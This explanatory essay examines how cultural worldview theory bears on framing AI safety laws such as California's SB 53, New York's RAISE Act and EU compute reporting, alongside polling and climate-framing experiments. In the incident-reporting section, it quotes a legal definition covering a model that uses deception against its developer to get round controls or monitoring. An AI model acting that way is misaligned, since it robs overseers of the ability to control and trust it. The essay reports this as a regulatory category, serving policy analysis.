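# Framing AI safety regulations to fit diverse cultural worldviews

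## What are cultural worldviews, and which AI rules are at issue?

AI safety regulations are legal duties on companies that build or release AI systems, meant to prevent serious accidents and misuse. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that train the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must do so within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025).

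People can interpret this duty differently. Some may see it as public protection, like a duty to report a chemical leak, and others as paperwork that gives officials a new reason to ask questions. People who distrust large technology companies may see it as finally making those companies admit their failures. A panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), showed part of this range. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia defended state laws of this kind because Congress had not acted. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of computer and communications firms, warned that differing state requirements would burden smaller businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state had adopted.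 All three agreed that AI needs more oversight.

Since the 1980s, some risk researchers have argued that such reactions follow from people's values. They use "cultural worldview" to mean a stable set of preferences about how society should be ordered, such as how much hierarchy or collective responsibility it should have. If worldviews do shape how people respond to AI rules, legislators have reason to consider how a rule will seem to people whose worldviews differ from their own, and whether one rule can win acceptance across several worldviews.

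### Grid and group

The scheme behind this research comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who applied it to environmental and technological dangers in their book *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people notice the dangers that fit their preferred way of life and overlook others, so disputes about risk are partly about what a good society looks like. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later turned the scheme into a survey instrument and describes its two dimensions in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

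Douglas called one dimension "group". In a strong-group society, people deal with one another constantly and depend on one another to get what they want, while in a weak-group society they compete and must fend for themselves, without collective help or interference. The other dimension, "grid", is how far a person's category determines what they may do. In a high-grid society, explicit classifications such as sex, colour, office, family descent or age determine who gets which goods, posts and duties, while in a low-grid society no such category keeps anyone out of a role.

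Crossing the two dimensions gives four outlooks. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, place them as follows.

| Outlook | Grid | Group | What its adherents value or believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchism | High | Strong | Order, with a role for everyone; a person's position confers the right to decide |
| Egalitarianism | Low | Strong | Equality and fairness, with an equal part for all in decisions |
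| Individualism | Low | Weak | Free choice, even where it leaves some people with much more power than others |
| Fatalism | High | Weak | Unseen forces beyond human control settle most things, and other people are unreliable |

Each outlook is supposed to bring its own worries, and the standard example is pollution. On this account, individualists dismiss claims of environmental danger because accepting them would justify restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists dismiss them because they hear an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians find the claims easy to believe because they already see industry as a source of unjust inequality. Fatalists tend to regard nature as unpredictable and to disengage. Douglas and Wildavsky proposed this as a theory about ways of life. Kahan and others later developed the psychological mechanism and ran experiments on it.

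### Kahan's two scales

To test the theory, researchers had to measure people's outlooks. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made the first serious attempt around 1990, using opinion surveys from San Francisco and Oakland. He built separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and later added one for fatalism. Kahan finds two faults in this method. First, other researchers often found that people's answers within a single scale were inconsistent with one another. Second, because each outlook had its own scale, the same person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory then makes no definite prediction about which risks that person will take seriously.

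Kahan and his collaborators in the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, used two scales instead of four. Hierarchy–egalitarianism stands for grid, and individualism–communitarianism stands for group. Respondents say how far they agree with each of a set of statements, and their answers put each of them at exactly one point on a map. These are examples from the four ends:

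- Hierarchy: "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."
- Egalitarianism: "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal."
- Individualism: "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."
- Communitarianism: "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met."

The full version has 30 statements and the short version has 12, six for each scale. The scales are statistically reliable in American samples. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a scale move together, is 0.76 for the short individualism scale and 0.84 for the short hierarchy scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

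Reliability does not establish what the scales measure, though, and the wording of their items matters when they are applied to AI rules. One item on the full individualism scale is "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." If people who agree with that statement also oppose licensing AI developers, the survey has nearly measured the same opinion twice. Worldview research is more informative when the scales predict beliefs about facts, such as the likelihood of a serious AI accident, than when they predict support for regulation itself.

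The items on the hierarchy scale are mostly about race, gender, the family and the distribution of wealth. They hardly cover respect for officials or for expert judgement, so a high scorer will not necessarily trust a government regulator. Douglas herself objected that cultural cognition followed American political disputes too closely and was unfair to hierarchists.

The corners of the two schemes also don't fully match. Kahan's map has a corner for people who combine hierarchy with individualism, which in American terms means favouring both traditional ranks and free markets. In Douglas and Wildavsky's scheme, that corner (high grid and weak group) belongs to the fatalist, who expects little from markets or anything else. So the "individualists" in one study and the "hierarchical individualists" in another may be rather different people.

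### Party, ideology and nation

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011) makes a case for measuring worldviews as well as party and left–right ideology. It reports that conservatism correlates with hierarchy at about 0.4 and with individualism at about 0.25. Squared, those figures mean that conservatism shares about 16 per cent of its variation with hierarchy and about 6 per cent with individualism. A single left–right scale could therefore misplace many people, especially on issues that divide egalitarian individualists from hierarchical communitarians. The project also maintains that party and ideology predict beliefs well only among people who know a lot about politics, while the cultural scales also work among people who know less.

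This summary calls for some caution because the designers are describing their own results, and it dates from 2011. American voters may have sorted themselves more tightly since then, which would raise the correlations. In a literature review, Borozdina and colleagues support the broad point, noting that egalitarians lean towards the Democrats and individualists towards the Republicans, while hierarchists often move between liberal and conservative policies.

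Republicans have already taken opposite sides in a dispute over AI regulation, so party alone could not have predicted who would take which side. HB 286, a 2026 bill by Fiefia, the Republican Utah legislator, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. The Republican White House then wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Nobody measured the worldviews of the people involved, and their disagreement may have had more to do with the powers of the states than with hierarchy or individualism.

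A party also differs from a worldview such as egalitarianism in that it is an organisation, with leaders who can tell followers where to stand on a bill that few of them have read.

Cultural worldviews are distinct from national culture. Worldview research studies differences among people within one country, whereas statements such as "Koreans are more collectivist than Americans" compare national averages. Worldview scales may not measure the same thing in every country. Borozdina and colleagues gave the same twelve statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul, and the Seoul answers to the hierarchism statements did not form a consistent scale.

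### Changing the words and changing the rule

Framing means choosing which aspect, value or label of an issue to put forward, while the rule itself may stay the same. Supporters of SB 53, for example, have described it in different ways, none of which changes what a company must do when something goes wrong. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, he presented it as a way to protect communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive", in a statement reproduced in Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. A California Assembly committee analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A speaker who wanted to appeal to critics of the industry could emphasize the bill's whistleblower protections and fines.

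That suggests a change affects the rule itself, not just its wording, if a company, an official or a member of the public would have to do something differently. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, exempting small firms or promising to keep reports confidential would change the rule, while calling the same duty "transparency" or "accountability" would change only the wording.

The distinction is easy to lose in practice because politicians often change a rule's wording and content together. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, is an example. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan,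 proposed that more protective state laws should stand and only weaker ones give way. A speaker could call either version a national standard, although the first limits what states may demand and the second only sets a minimum. Anyone who came to support the bill after the change might well be responding to the new content and not to any new wording.

Changing a rule so that more people can accept it is legitimate, and it may work better than changing how the rule is described. But if an experiment changes both the rule and its wording, researchers cannot tell which change affected opinion. A frame can also misrepresent the law, and judging whether it does requires knowing what the law says.

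### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about defined failures or harms involving an AI system. In California the duty falls on frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially. From 2027 Cal OES will publish anonymised totals once a year. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

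New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets stricter reporting deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause names only "large" developers, those with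 yearly revenues above $500 million, although the duty to report also covers smaller frontier developers.

What counts as an incident is much narrower than the everyday sense of the word. The New York text lists four cases:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
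- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

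Only the deception clause covers a warning sign; the others apply once harm has happened. A chatbot that gives one user bad medical advice, or a hiring tool that discriminates, would normally fall outside the definition. Supporters therefore exaggerate when they promise that companies must now disclose all their failures, as do opponents who complain that the law requires a government form for every software bug.

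The law also limits who can see the reports. New York exempts them from its freedom-of-information law, and from 2028 the public will get anonymised, aggregated information. Someone who describes the rule as a check on corporate power should add that officials do most of the checking.

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All of these laws could still change. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal statute overrides them. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, but her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).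 In California, further AI safety legislation is still at the proposal stage. The state government published recommendations for it on 18 November 2026, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### Compute reporting

Compute reporting is a duty to notify an authority when the computing power ("compute") used to train a model, or the hardware available for it, passes a threshold. Compute is a rough proxy for a model's capability, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do.

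The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has further duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. These provisions have applied since August 2025.

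The American counterpart, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute in its place.

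State laws in California and New York still use the 10^26 figure, but to determine which developers they cover. The figure does not by itself require anyone to notify the state when a training run exceeds it. If a survey question mentions "compute thresholds" without specifying coverage or notification, respondents could answer about either.

### Licensing

Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing an AI system. It is the most demanding of the three instruments because a regulator can refuse permission. No American law requires a license for frontier models, and the best-known proposals come from two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

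The two senators' framework of September 2023, an outline for legislation, proposed a true licence. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body, which could grant licences on conditions such as testing before release. The bill the senators introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy an advanced system unless they took part and gave the department the information it asked for, but they would not have to pass the tests. This makes the bill a testing mandate, though an opponent could understandably call it a licence, since a company that stayed out could not lawfully release its model. Neither proposal has become law.

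Other measures come close to requiring official approval before release. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, as Lau and colleagues note. Officials could then stop a release, but developers would not all have to ask first. New York's RAISE Act is nearer in form, because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. But the statement is required to list only names, addresses, owners and points of contact, and the section does not require an official to approve the model.

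## How far do values divide people over AI risk and AI rules?

Framing can help only where people disagree partly because of their values. One detailed survey of values and AI attitudes dates from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Most polls from 2025 and 2026 group people by party rather than worldview.

### Values and AI attitudes in 2021

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed two groups in April and May 2021. The first was 3,524 American adults, recruited through an online panel to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The second was 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course at Georgia Tech. The researchers call the students experts. Most of them worked in computing, though only about 12 per cent worked directly on AI.

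Respondents answered the questions about values first, so that thinking about AI would not affect those answers. Four statements measured each of four values. The researchers adapted the statements on individualism and egalitarianism from Kahan's scales, and added statements on general risk aversion (caution in everyday life) and "techno-skepticism" (for example, "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable"). Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, whether AI would benefit them and society, whether they supported its use, and whether it should be "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". Because the last two were separate questions, respondents could favour careful management without favouring government regulation.

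The researchers analysed the public sample with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions together. In it, demographic traits (including political orientation) and values affect how much benefit people expect from AI, and all of these affect support for using and governing it. To find out what the values contributed, they refitted the model with every path from values to AI attitudes set to zero. The table shows the share of the differences between respondents that each version explains.

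| Attitude | Without values | With values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |
| I support the use of AI | 46% | 47% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled how much it could explain about people's views on AI governance. Values added almost nothing to its explanation of support for using AI, because the model already included expected benefit, and people who expect to benefit from AI want it used. The researchers urge caution about the result on use for technical reasons. Expected benefit was much less related to views on governance. Someone who expects to benefit from AI may still want it regulated, and telling people about AI's advantages is unlikely to change their views on the rules much.

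These figures are for all four values together, and only individualism and egalitarianism are cultural worldviews in Douglas's sense. Techno-skepticism is close to being an opinion about AI already. If it accounted for most of the result, the table would provide little evidence about worldviews, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the four values.

The direction of some effects was also unexpected. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as they usually are to new technology. Egalitarians were more favourable too, even to AI weapons, although they tend to be wary of other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The individualism and egalitarianism scales used only statements that a high scorer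 agrees with, so these people would score high on both and might well agree that AI is beneficial. The main results changed little when the researchers removed inattentive respondents, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, because attentive people can also have this tendency.

Conservatives and older people were more hesitant about using AI but less willing to have the government regulate it. The experts and the public both strongly favoured "careful management" and were less supportive of government regulation. The experts supported careful management somewhat more than the public did, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation almost equally.

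These findings predate ChatGPT by a year and a half, as well as every American law on frontier AI. They are also correlational, and the researchers note that models with different causes and effects could fit the same data.

### Worry in both parties

By 2025 Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe a survey of 5,023 adults that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, ran that June. AI's growing use in daily life made 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited. (The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.)

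The two parties had been moving in opposite directions, so their agreement in 2025 may only mark the point where they crossed. The Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and then to 51. A year later, 52 per cent of all Americans gave the same answer, according to SSRS, a survey firm, so overall concern had hardly changed.

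Democrats were more worried than Republicans on other questions from autumn 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties still wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and the protection of workers.

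The size of the party gap depends on the risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports results from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. Sixty-eight per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. The figures were 40 and 24 per cent for human extinction, and 66 and 36 per cent for growing economic inequality. Douglas and Wildavsky would have predicted the gap on inequality, since egalitarians worry most about it. But the pollsters reported results by party, not by egalitarianism, and Democrats who complain about inequality in general would probably give this answer about almost any new industry.

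### Whether to regulate, and who should do it

Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation in four 2026 polls that worded the question differently. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports spring results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) covers a May survey of 1,002 registered voters. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, which also publishes guidance on political messaging. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers only likely voters in Georgia.

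| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules should put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara, May |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research, October |
| The government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March |

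The gap grows from 6 points to 24 as the questions involve government more. This pattern is only suggestive, because the samples and months differ. Respondents may also treat the last question as a verdict on the current administration, and a Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to say that a Republican government has neglected to make them.

Overall, 65 per cent of the Annenberg sample said "too little" and only 8 per cent said "too much". The August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) reports that 68 per cent said "too little" when the centre asked again in June and July, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans. The rise is within the margin of error. Among independents, the figure was 61 per cent in both surveys under the centre's new way of sorting them; the earlier spring figure of 72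 per cent used the old sorting.

The 1,330 respondents to the spring survey also said whether Kamala Harris, had she been president, would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Donald Trump. Among Democrats, 73 per cent said better, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. This 65-point gap was far larger than the 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little.

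The centre points out that the 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among the eight issues it tested, but it was the smallest by only one point. The May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) puts the gap on prescription drug prices at 66 points and the others at 74 to 79. The 24 per cent who thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, the highest share for any issue, are a better sign that opinion is still open.

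The parties also disagree about international cooperation. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In a Pew survey from March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In the same survey, 54 per cent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, and neither party trusted China.

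Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI seems to depend more on who holds the presidency than on national loyalty or respect for authority. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares Pew's surveys over time. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, against 54 per cent of Democrats. By February 2026, under Trump, the Republican figure had fallen to 61 per cent and the Democratic figure had risen to 74 per cent. Worldviews are by definition stable, so they can hardly explain a reversal within two years.

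The polls therefore suggest that most people in both parties agree that AI needs rules, but that the parties disagree about who should make them. They differ when a question names a politician, a foreign authority or an international arrangement. A message about the dangers of AI would address the smaller disagreement, over whether rules are needed.

The distinction has limits, though, because some questions about who should regulate hardly divide the parties. In the spring Annenberg survey, 15 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans wanted the states to take the lead. More Democrats than Republicans preferred the federal government (57 per cent against 48), but the rest of both parties were mostly unsure. Politicians in Washington, by contrast, have fought hard over this question. Majorities in both parties also lack confidence in the federal government as a regulator, though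 the party that doubts it more has changed. Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry.

The choice between government and industry does not follow party lines neatly either. In the May poll, 51 per cent of voters gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI and 54 per cent gave it to the technology industry, so some must have chosen both. One Republican from Toccoa, Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that regulation had "got to be dual". When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whether Congress should take control of AI development or the industry should monitor itself, men and people over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the industry. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found only modest differences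 between left and right over government regulation and private self-regulation.

Neither party has a firm advantage on AI yet. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll from early March in which voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. In April, when Fox News asked which party would handle it better, 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, and 84 per cent of Republicans chose their own party. The two results are compatible, because people with no strong view of either party's AI policy will still name their own party if they have to pick one.

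Some researchers expect this openness to end. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada about who would gain and lose economically from AI, and sorted them into four groups based on their answers. According to Dolan's summary of the work, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026), these beliefs already line up with existing political preferences. People who feel threatened want policies that slow or stop job losses, while optimists prefer retraining and education. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this difference. But the survey was about jobs, and a voter who is optimistic about employment could still want companies to report dangerous failures.

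### Priorities and costs

People who share a fear of AI can still rank it differently against other things they want. Respondents don't have to weigh these when a poll asks only about "more regulation", and support looks less solid when pollsters mention a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the AP-NORC results, too, Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm.

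Navigator Research reports that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome an AI law but would not punish anyone for failing to pass one.

It is also unclear which rules people have in mind, because the Annenberg question mentions regulating "artificial intelligence" and no particular rule. The 65 per cent therefore does not measure support for licensing, incident reporting or compute reporting. In the centre's summer survey, the areas where most people expected AI to do harm were privacy and data security (69 per cent), children's safety online (61 per cent), jobs (58 per cent) and the accuracy of online news and information (51 per cent). The incident-reporting laws in California and New York deal mainly with catastrophic risks and the control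 of frontier models. Someone who says the government has done too little may be thinking of a child's use of a chatbot or a lost job, and might consider these laws irrelevant.

These polls also don't show which values lie behind the answers. A Democrat who wants regulation might be an egalitarian suspicious of rich companies or someone who simply dislikes Trump's friends in the industry, and the two would respond to different arguments. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) comes closer to measuring outlook. In its large survey of American adults, concern about AI varied with trust in science, experience of using a chatbot, and whether people favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. But a preference for precaution is a view about technology, and people with different ideas of a good society can share it.

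### How much do worldview scales explain?

Pollsters could add Kahan's short scales to their questionnaires, but some researchers doubt that the results would be very informative. In the 1990s the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that cultural theory explained only a small share of the variation in how people perceive risks. On this view, values may be real and measurable but still do little to predict whether a given person fears a given technology.

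Kahan's defence is partly that his two scales are more reliable than the older ones and predict risk perceptions better, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note. It also helps his case that a small share of explained variation can go with a difference between groups large enough to decide a referendum. Suppose half of a population are individualists, half of it sees a grave risk in some technology, and the two traits correlate at 0.3 in either direction. Individualism then explains 0.3 squared, or 9 per cent, of the variation in who sees the risk, yet 65 per cent of one group would see it, compared with 35 per cent of the other.

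By the same calculation, if the two parties are equal in size, the Annenberg gap between 77 and 53 per cent on "too little" means that party explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in that answer. Party explains over 40 per cent of the variation on the question about Harris and Trump. Party is important in American politics despite the first figure, so a low figure for worldview does not by itself show that worldview is unimportant.

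People's own answers are not very steady either. Most of the Annenberg respondents took part in both waves, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between spring and summer. Their answers from four months earlier therefore explain only about 41 per cent of the variation in the later ones, so a general scale of values is unlikely to explain most of it. By that standard, the 2021 study did respectably in explaining 20 per cent of the variation in views on government regulation, though that figure combines demographic traits, expected benefit and all four values.

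Sjöberg's criticism still matters for anyone planning a separate message for each worldview. Even when the average difference between worldviews is sizeable, many individualists want strict rules and many egalitarians don't, so a message that assumes otherwise will often reach people whose views it gets wrong.

The scales have other problems that would remain even if they explained more of the variation. In two small pilot surveys, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that a short version of Kahan's scales, with statements worded in both directions, was unreliable. They dropped the negatively worded statements because other researchers had found the same problem with them. This improved reliability but makes the results harder to compare with Kahan's. The team also treated individualism and egalitarianism separately, whereas Kahan's hypothesis is about groups defined by their positions on both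 dimensions.

Critics also object that Kahan's scales do not measure hierarchy or fatalism separately. For AI, the lack of a separate fatalism measure may matter more. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, said of AI to reporters covering the AP-NORC poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," according to the Los Angeles Times. One remark does not show that he is a fatalist, but a survey using only Kahan's two scales would not measure that attitude, and a person who holds it may not care which values a law appeals to.

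## Does a policy that fits people's values change what they believe about a risk?

Surveys can show that people's values correlate with their opinions about AI, but not that the values produce the opinions. Experiments on other risks, mostly climate change, come closer to showing cause. In a typical experiment, everyone reads the same scientific evidence, but the researchers vary the remedy presented with it. If groups shown different remedies judge the evidence differently, the remedy has affected what they believe.

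Other experiments measure support for a policy or a candidate rather than beliefs about a risk. Either can change without the other. For example, a voter may accept a reporting rule without finding AI any more dangerous than before, or may come to fear AI and still reject every proposed rule.

### How a remedy could affect a belief

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues explain the proposed mechanism in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, using climate change as the example. A claim about a danger suggests a remedy, so if industrial emissions are heating the planet, somebody will have to restrict industry. That remedy implies a judgement about commerce and the people who run it, which offends hierarchical individualists and suits egalitarian communitarians. Each group comes to treat one belief as its own, and a member who departs from it risks losing friends and allies.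 Being wrong does that member very little harm by comparison, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. So people look for flaws in evidence that would put them at odds with their group and readily accept evidence that would not, mostly without noticing.

On this account, readers judge information both by what it shows about the world and by what accepting it would mean for people like them. Clearer evidence helps only with the first judgment. But Kahan and colleagues regard such disputes as exceptions. People never divided along cultural lines over the risks of power lines, the side effects of antibiotics or the suspected link between mobile phones and tumours, and most people follow the experts on such matters.

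People may split in this way even without a long public dispute. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues surveyed 1,850 Americans for *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Most knew little or nothing about nanotechnology but had an opinion on it anyway, and their gut feeling about the technology was the best predictor of that opinion. Those who also read a balanced account of its risks and benefits were more divided along cultural and political lines than those who read nothing.

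Officials also reacted quickly to nanotechnology. In December 2006, Berkeley, California, became the first government in the United States to regulate it. The city required facilities to report how they would handle, monitor and contain nanoparticles. Its hazardous waste director had never heard of the technology until a university proposed a laboratory there.

Kahan describes identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject evidence according to whether the conclusion threatens their standing in their group. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University proposed a simpler process, solution aversion, in which people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the remedy. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). He told VICE News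 that the effect was about personal ideology rather than group membership. Even a hermit who hated taxes could therefore show solution aversion.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If people dislike the remedy itself, a more agreeable one should help, whoever proposes it, but if they fear for their standing, the same remedy may become acceptable once people like them endorse it. *The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Kahan, Gastil and colleagues, 2007) found some support for the second explanation in an experiment on compulsory vaccination of schoolgirls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. Participants were less divided when someone who shared their values argued for the side they didn't expect. The policy was the same throughout, so dislike of it can't explain the change. Most experiments that vary the remedy fit both explanations, because the remedies people dislike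 are usually ones their group dislikes too.

### Nuclear power, pollution controls and geoengineering

The same 2007 report, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Second National Risk & Culture Study*, describes an early test of whether the proposed solution affects belief in a risk. Participants received information suggesting that global warming exists, that humans cause it and that it poses serious dangers. Some were told that the solution was stricter pollution control, and others that it was more nuclear power, which individualists tend to admire. People with individualistic and hierarchical outlooks became less willing to accept the information when the solution was pollution control and more willing when it was nuclear power, even though neither solution has any bearing on whether the planet is warming.

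The report's total of some 5,000 Americans covers all its surveys and experiments, on subjects from school shootings to terrorism. The later geoengineering experiment is more informative about climate change because it shows how much each side's views changed.

Geoengineering means large technical interventions to offset warming, such as machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air or vessels that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. Kahan and colleagues recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England and gave each of them one of three news stories:

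- a pollution story, in which scientists called for a limit on carbon dioxide even stricter than the United Nations target, with pictures of smokestacks and of women under a "save the climate" banner
- a geoengineering story, in which the scientists called for more investment in geoengineering as a necessary and more effective alternative to stricter limits, with drawings of the machines
- an unrelated story about a town that made property developers post bonds to cover the cost of traffic lights

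Everyone then read the same article, which combined two real scientific papers. It reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought and that planned limits on emissions would not prevent environmental catastrophes. Participants rated how valid the study was and answered questions about the dangers of climate change.

Compared with the pollution story, the geoengineering story raised hierarchical individualists' rating of the study by 0.17 of a standard deviation and lowered egalitarian communitarians' rating by 0.20. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.37, slightly more than half of it because egalitarian communitarians, who would normally have believed the study, believed it less. Average trust in the study hardly changed.

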